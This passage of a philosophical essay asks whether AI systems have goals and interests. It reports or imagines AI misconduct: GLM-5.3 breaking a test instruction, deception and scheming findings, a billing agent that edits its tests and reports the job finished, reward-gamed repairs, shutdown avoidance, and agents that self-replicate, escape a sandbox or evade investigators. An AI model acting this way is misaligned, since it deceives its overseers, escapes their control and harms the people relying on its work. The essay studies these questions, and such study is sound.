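Keshet adds that randomness should not be confused with choice. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program draws one, so the same question can get different answers. This is fair, since a die doesn't choose to land on six. But it doesn't show that choice is absent, because developers can also set a model to produce the most probable token every time. Keshet also says that models learn from correct text and draw tokens at random only after training. This is true of pre-training, but reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers the model itself produced.

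The conclusion about responsibility may still be correct, but it does not settle whether models have goals. A border collie wants to herd, even though it presumably never thinks of its herding as its own act and nobody holds it responsible in Keshet's sense.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. Choi's starting point is the difference between a multiplication table and a method of multiplying. Choi measures a system by

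log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. A table needs a new entry for each problem, so C grows faster than log N and the ratio falls towards zero. A method can have a fixed description and still solve ever longer problems, so the ratio grows without limit. Choi says that such a method *knows* its subject, and identifies intentionality with the existence of a fixed mechanism of this kind, whether in silicon or in living tissue. How the mechanism came about is left for separate treatment.

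This removes any bias towards brains, but part of the old distinction comes back. Choi holds that outputs are correct only relative to a specified domain, and that the mechanism and the domain together constitute meaning. Dennett's coin detector kept the same mechanism when it moved from America to Panama, but its owners changed which coins it was right to accept. So one can still ask whether the domain depends on a system's users or on something about the system itself. Choi's measure also doesn't cover goals. A program that multiplies perfectly knows multiplication in Choi's sense, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

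### Learning to act for later rewards

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which kinds of training give a system goals and not just functions. Butlin starts from Dretske's view that learning can give an internal state its function, and objects that this view counts too much as action. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, learned to respond to pictures of pandas because its internal states matched those pictures. That satisfies Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet only labels pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

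During training, AlexNet received the right label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A program that learns to play a video game by reinforcement is in a different position. Its moves change what it faces next, and the score doesn't tell it which move would have been best. To do well, it has to make moves that pay off only later. One method keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation, and corrects it after every move by some fraction of

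R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, R is the reward it brought, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that opening a door earns nothing, while pulling a lever behind it earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the calculated difference. In the first game, the door's estimate stays at 0, and pulling the lever raises the lever's estimate to 5. In the second, opening the door leads to a situation worth 5, so the difference is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the door's estimate rises to 2.25. The program will come to prefer opening the door, although doing so has never earned a point.

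Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and holds that systems capable of it are agents in a minimal sense. His account explains how a tendency to bring about a result can lead a system to take the steps towards it, which Wright's account left vague. The standard it sets is clear but low, because it requires no feelings or reflection.

By this standard, pre-training doesn't make a language model an agent, because it resembles AlexNet's training. The training program supplies the right token, and the model's guess doesn't change the text that follows. Training on long tasks is different. Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 by training it more on long jobs like those an engineer would face. In such a job, reading an error log brings no reward by itself but may lead to a working repair an hour later. If the reward for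 the repair also makes the model more likely to read the log, the model has learned to do one thing for the sake of another.

### Whether there is one agent to have the goal

Goldstein and Levinstein set a higher standard, asking whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models act stably enough to have desires. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a large job into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by how the agent represents the code and what it is trying to achieve.

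They give several reasons for caution. The agent's objectives come from a user's instructions, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence what the agent does, with no clear ranking among them. Most seriously, a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

The lack of memory is probably the least important of these. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories can still want his lunch, and a developer can give an agent a file of notes to read at the start of each session. Instability is harder to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variety. These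 suggestions make different predictions. If the goal is to please the user, then changing what the user seems to want should change the behaviour systematically, while rewording the same request should not. People have found that rewording sometimes does change the behaviour, which counts against a single goal.

### Where a goal comes from

An agent can get a goal from its instructions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, significantly affected how often GPT-5 deceived people. This kind of goal seems the most obviously borrowed, because the developer can replace it by typing a new sentence. But the new sentence works by changing the states that guide the model, whereas the coin detector's purpose could change without any change inside it. If the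 developer left the prompt alone and merely announced that the model now had a different goal, the developer would be wrong.

Training can instil a more lasting disposition. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to read and reason about a written rule against covert action before they acted. Covert action meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across a variety of tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. A disposition that holds across many prompts still comes from the developer, but it has a better claim to belong to the model than one that lasts for a single conversation, in the sense that it explains more of what the model does.

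Sometimes a model seems to have a goal that nobody intended. OpenAI expects this where training makes a model trade one objective off against another, and compares the model to a stock trader who learns that breaking the law and hiding it earns more than obeying it. A model can also develop an unintended skill without developing a goal of using it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly on finding weaknesses in software, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. On one test, it completed 105 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for its predecessor.

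### Departure from the maker's aim

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular. The researchers asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software and told it not to output code from memory. It repeatedly did so anyway, and used that code to reach correct answers. One could interpret this as the model having a goal of its own, to get the answer, or simply as a failure to follow an instruction.

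Disobedience is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to have its own goals. A jammed toaster burns the toast against everyone's wishes, but nobody thinks it has its own goals, and the collie has its own goals even though it does exactly what its breeders hoped for. Better evidence of a rival goal would be persistence and plasticity. If Irregular had blocked the model's memorised code and the model had then looked for the answer in another forbidden place, that would be evidence that it was aiming at the answer. If it had kept producing useless scraps of memorised code, habit would be the better explanation.

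"Error" is also ambiguous here, because what developers want can differ from what training rewards. The researchers warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking. In a model trained that way, breaking the rule would be an error by the developers' standard but not by the standard of selected effects, because training would have favoured the disposition for producing that behaviour. Similarly, the painful eyes in Plantinga's story did what they were selected to do, even though this was bad for their owners.

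### Reasoning about training itself

A model could in principle have a goal and act to keep it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

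This is evidence that a model can connect what it does now with how training will later shape it, which goes well beyond taking a step towards completing its current task. Acting on that connection would be unusual instrumental behaviour, because it aims to produce a disposition, possibly in a system that doesn't yet exist. Nobody had asked for this reasoning, so an instruction in the prompt can't explain the finding.

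GLM-5.3's reasoning is much weaker evidence that the goals are the model's own, because it seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' wishes, much as an executor carries out a will whether or not he likes its terms. The model also reasoned this way only occasionally. A lasting desire to preserve a goal would presumably show up whenever the goal was at risk, though the model may often fail to notice the risk.

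It is also unclear what such reasoning shows. OpenAI describes models late in reinforcement learning whose reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also correctly recognise that it is being tested but be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. OpenAI says the results of its work on scheming depend on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. A passage about protecting a goal may or may not have affected what the model did next.

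Researchers could adapt Dickinson's experiment with rats, which spoiled the reward, by convincing a model that no training will follow from a particular session. If the model then stopped the protective behaviour but did the rest of the task as before, it had probably been acting to influence its training. Comparing it with the previous model could also show where the behaviour came from. Xataka reports that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a pre-trained base and differ only in later training, so if only GLM-5.3 reasons this way, the later training is responsible.

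If such experiments did show that a goal had survived because the model acted to protect it, the goal would exist partly because of its own effects, like the stick that stays pinned to a rock by the eddy it makes. That would explain why the goal was hard to remove. But the stick gains nothing by staying there, so persistence alone doesn't show that the model gains anything.

### An agent on a long task

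Suppose an insurance company asks an agent to rewrite its billing program in a newer programming language. The new program must pass all 2,000 of the company's tests, and the agent must not change them. On the second day, twelve tests still fail. The agent tries four repairs, and none of them works. It then edits the twelve tests so that they pass, and on the third day it reports that the job is finished.

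The behaviour is clearly goal-directed by the standards of the 1943 essay on purpose. The gap between the test results and the required results controls what the agent does next, and the agent tries new routes when old ones fail. Its goal is less clear. It might be aiming at a working program or only at passed tests, just as the thermostat might be regulating the room or only its own sensor. The two normally go together, but engineers could separate them by planting a faulty test that only a broken program would pass. An agent that aimed at a working program would leave the program alone and report the test, while one that aimed at passing tests would break the program. The agent's edits on the second day already suggest that it aims at passing tests.

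What the agent's states are *for* depends on its training. If training favoured doing whatever the instructions say, the instructions give this general mechanism a more specific job, as the leaf does for the chameleon's. Here the job is to rewrite this program without touching the tests, so editing the tests is a malfunction. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, the editing is what the disposition is for. The agent might behave identically in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, the engineers would have to look at how its developer trained it.

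Butlin would count it as an agent if rewards for finished work had shaped its earlier steps. For Goldstein and Levinstein, three days of planning would support attributing beliefs and desires to it, but less strongly if a trivial rewording of the instructions made it leave the tests alone. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for free will: the system acts on goals and beliefs, it could have done something else, and those goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The agent meets the second condition, since it could have reported the twelve failures. Researchers could investigate the third by altering the internal states that seem to represent the goal and seeing whether the agent still edits the tests. An agent that met all three conditions would also meet any reasonable condition for acting on a goal.

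Dennett would say that if attributing the goal is the best way to predict what the agent does, there is no further question about whether it really has that goal. Searle would say that nothing in these three days bears on whether the agent is conscious, so nothing shows that it has real aims. On the organisational account, the agent has no ends of its own. It may save copies of its work and restart after a crash, but the company supplies the electricity and replaces the machines. The agent's continued running serves the task, as we would expect from Fourie's Aristotelian argument.

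Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, would call the agent an "agentic tool", a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. That describes the first day well but the second less well, because the company had ruled out what the agent then did. The aim that explains the edited tests was the agent's, since its states guided the editing and nobody at the company wanted it. Keshet holds that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use such systems should answer for the edits. The agent revised its plan several times but never questioned the task, and nothing it did shows whether it endorsed the plan or the task.

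When the company discovers the edited tests, it cancels the project. Its managers have lost three days, and some customers may have received the wrong bills. The agent's session ends, as it would have if the new program had worked.

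## Whether selection could give AI systems interests

The billing agent seemed to have nothing at stake in how its job turned out. A bacterium searching for food has more at stake, because bacteria that find food leave more descendants. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems could come under similar selection pressure, and whether they would then have interests of their own.

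### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armed forces may make selection a dominant force in AI development. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The argument relies on the conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success in spreading), which the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in a general form. AI systems can meet the inheritance condition without copying themselves if a company builds its next model from the code and data of the last one.

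Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a thing's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the thing intends to. He compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that is hard to switch off because it has become part of a company's daily operations. Suppose a thousand firms use each kind. Every three months, firms scrap 20 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, and replace them with copies of the systems that remain. After five years, about 91 per cent of the systems are hard to switch off, although no system tried to survive and no firm wanted this result.

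Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He counts a system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it has no concept of a person. By that standard the power loom was selfish, since it spread at the expense of hand weavers. His conclusion could therefore be true of systems that want nothing.

### Dogs, airliners and domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which has made many breeds meek. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using Lewontin's minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, and then predicting the results of a narrower kind of selection, in which nobody chooses.

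Boudry and Friederich adopt Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, copying is faithful apart from occasional small changes, traits pass from parents to offspring, and success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is further from these cases, because engineers make large changes on purpose and companies borrow from their rivals. But Boudry and Friederich care most about whether someone with foresight decides which variants continue. They call AI domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, which is the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated.

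Suppose inspectors in the earlier example also scrap 15 per cent of the remaining hard-to-stop systems every three months. The share of such systems then falls to about 29 per cent in five years. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but selection now favours systems that are easier to stop.

Hendrycks foresaw this objection and replies that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so a firm with strict inspectors might lose business to one with none. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines competed for passengers and still became safer, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI has far more uses than an airliner and is harder to understand. Which traits spread therefore depends on what customers, regulators and armies reward, not on competition alone.

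Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, as fighting dogs show. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and they would be dangerous because they served their breeders' ends well. Boudry and Friederich would call an agent selfish in the full sense only if its own continued existence were an unconditional goal, whatever its designers wanted. They agree with Hendrycks that such goals could evolve if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

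### The case for "evolvable AI"

In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue that this danger deserves more attention. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They say that in ecosystems selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple things.

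Part of their evidence is Tierra, a digital world that Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody scored them. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites then evolved that had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, so they used a neighbour's. Hosts evolved resistance, and hyperparasites exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared and cheats invaded them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Ray thought artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because in artificial selection "organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

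Breeding can also go wrong by producing programs that pass the breeder's test without doing what the breeder wanted, as the billing agent may have done. Adaptive Software's *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another experiment, it produced a program that deleted the file of correct answers, after which every program got a perfect score. Neither program served any interest of its own.

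Tierra is good evidence of what can happen once programs copy themselves with changes and nobody chooses among them. It is weaker evidence that AI systems are close to doing this, since Ray wrote the first self-copying program and supplied the memory. The parasites "cheated" only in the sense that they used something they did not help provide.

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication mainly because AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which might help an AI system escape. Farmers selected for more milk or larger cobs of maize, which don't help a cow or a plant do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour variants that get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But the article concedes, as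 The Brighter Side of News reports, that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained the systems.

### The exchange in July

PNAS published a critical letter from Boudry in July, and his *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same case at greater length. He argues that the article's examples of AI moving towards an ecosystem are still examples of breeding. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. But people chose the programming problems used in the tests, and scores on them largely determine which agents produce successors.

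Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so users, hobbyists and criminals all do some of the selecting. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that dogs and crops had thousands of them. If a criminal breeds an AI system for fraud, the purpose of the fraud is the criminal's.

He also denies that greater cognitive ability brings a desire to escape, noting that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He is right that ability and motive are separate. But the chess example doesn't remove the worry about control, because skill at chess is no use for escaping, while an agent that can write code and find weaknesses in software already has some of the abilities it would need.

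In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that breeders can judge complex systems only by how they behave, and so may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. It has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about a hundred times in a million uses. Boudry later answered that dog breeders also worked without understanding what was going on inside their animals. That is true, but a flaw in an AI model can harm more people than a flaw in one dog, because a company may run the same model in a million places.

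The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or did so by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Evolution also requires variation, however, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without any source of it.

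Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to things like its prompts and memories persist in later versions, what produces those changes, what favours some versions over others, and what outside resources it can reach. The self-copying experiments bear mainly on whether a system can create new instances and what resources it can reach, so Boudry is right that the experiments do not show evolution in the wild. He also thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves.

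### Boudry's locus of interest

After the exchange, Boudry argued in *What Does AI Want?* that today's language models do not really deceive anyone. His argument can be put in four steps.

1. Real deception serves an interest of the deceiver.
2. An interest requires a "locus of interest", meaning a feedback loop of differential replication in which something's own future survival or spread is at stake.
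3. Nothing about a deployed language model's future spread depends on how well it deceives people.
4. So a language model produces only the appearance of deception.

He also distinguishes two meanings of "goal": the non-negotiable drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context and go with a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

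The third step conflicts with Boudry's claim in his earlier essay that deception seems to lower a model's fitness because companies retrain models against it. If companies remove the deceptive tendencies they detect, whether a deception succeeds can affect which tendencies later models have. Boudry could answer that this makes no difference to the model already in use. But a moth's disguise also affects which disguises later moths have, and he says the interest in that case ultimately belongs to the moth's genes.

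This makes his notion of interest a poor guide to what an individual system wants. If AI systems formed lineages, the interest would belong to whatever information passed from one system to the next, and that interest might be very different from what any one agent was trying to do. Tierra's parasites also had a locus of interest by Boudry's standard, though it is hard to believe anything went well or badly for them. The requirement of replication is also open to question. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

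Having a goal doesn't seem to require an interest in one's own persistence, as the homing torpedo shows. Swampman has no evolutionary history, but if he is thirsty he presumably wants water. Most human goals don't fit Boudry's description either. A woman running for the 8.15 train has a narrow, context-dependent goal, which she will drop if her meeting is cancelled. She also has deeper drives, but her running is directed at the train whether or not her survival depends on catching it. Boudry's conditions suit selfish goals much better, and he is right that we can't assume a system has selfish goals just because it is intelligent.

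### What training rewards

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, but argues in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026) that they do not by default develop the drives around which organisms are built, such as the drive to survive. He says that biological selection acts on whole organisms, which must survive to reproduce, while machine learning selects parameters, designs and training procedures for their usefulness, without aiming at any system's own persistence.

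The contrast between parts and wholes is less sharp than he suggests. Genes spread because of what whole animals do, just as training keeps parameters because of what the whole model does. The more important difference is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, while training favours whatever scores well.

These can overlap. Suppose a model earns a reward only if it finishes a ten-hour job, and another program sometimes shuts it down halfway. If the model can prevent the shutdown, training may reinforce the steps that do so, just as it can reinforce opening a door to reach a lever. Drexler allows for such cases, which he calls "contingent" agency because they depend on choices of training and design that developers can change. He also says he needs to show only that some ways of building highly capable AI avoid dangerous drives. Showing this is enough to refute the claim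 that such drives are inevitable, but not to predict what companies will build.

### Drives learned from human text

Language models also learn from the writings of people who feared death and wanted power. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". He thinks drives acquired this way differ from an organism's because they depend on context and developers can modify them. Boudry compares such drives to a model's declarations of love. He says a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say.

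A drive can depend on context and still be real, like that of a collie, which herds only when there is something to herd. A drive learned from books can be real too. Don Quixote got his ambition from romances of chivalry, but he really meant to be a knight, and the ambition guides what he does even when nothing around him fits the story. An actor playing him has no such ambition and stops behaving like a knight when the play ends.

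Researchers could look for the same difference in a model. If it resists being switched off in a scenario that reads like a thriller, they could give it the same choice during routine payroll work. If the resistance disappears, the model was probably playing a part. If the model still resists, and finds another method when the first one fails, it has a goal of staying on, wherever it learned that goal.

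Such a goal could be real without serving the model's interests. Selection favoured a fear of death in animals because it kept them alive. People wrote about that fear, and pre-training reinforced the same pattern in the model because it helped to predict their words. On a selected-effects theory, the pattern's function in the model would be to predict text. Keeping the model in existence would also be its function only if that effect had helped to preserve the pattern.

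### Systems that only wait

Boudry's claim that language models will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything describes chatbots well but is out of date for agents. Someone has to start the billing agent, but it then works for three days and chooses each step itself. Rana and Singh cite a system that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

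One reader answered Boudry by citing an agent system, running OpenAI models, that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader says the system kept moving its base between public services over a weekend without human help, and calls this functional self-preservation. The system certainly wasn't waiting for input, though it may have moved only to finish its task.

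Whether a system waits for input is poor evidence about whether it has goals. A tick can cling to a stalk for months until a mammal brushes past, yet by Boudry's standard its genes have a great deal at stake. A clock runs all day without input and has no goals.

Suppose some agents did go feral, renting servers, paying for them with freelance work, and starting new agents with copies of their own notes, sometimes with changes. They would probably keep many of their trained habits at first. One agent's notes happen to include a rule to keep every invoice small. Investigators look mainly at large invoices and shut down the agents that send them, so after many rounds of copying, nearly all the surviving agents follow the rule. Small invoices would then be for avoiding investigators, just as bitter leaves are for repelling caterpillars, even though nobody gave the invoices that purpose.

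The agents might also plan improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could work out what it needs to replicate and then find the code. Changes to the notes would then no longer be blind, but the investigators and the cost of servers would still affect which changes lasted.

This lineage would have interests in Boudry's sense, since its future spread would depend on what its members did. But a single agent need not have any interest in its own survival. Hendrycks points out that selfishness, as he defines it, can lead an agent to sacrifice itself for similar agents. If shutting down one agent left more money for its copies, selection could favour agents that shut themselves down, as it favoured ants that burst to defend their colony.
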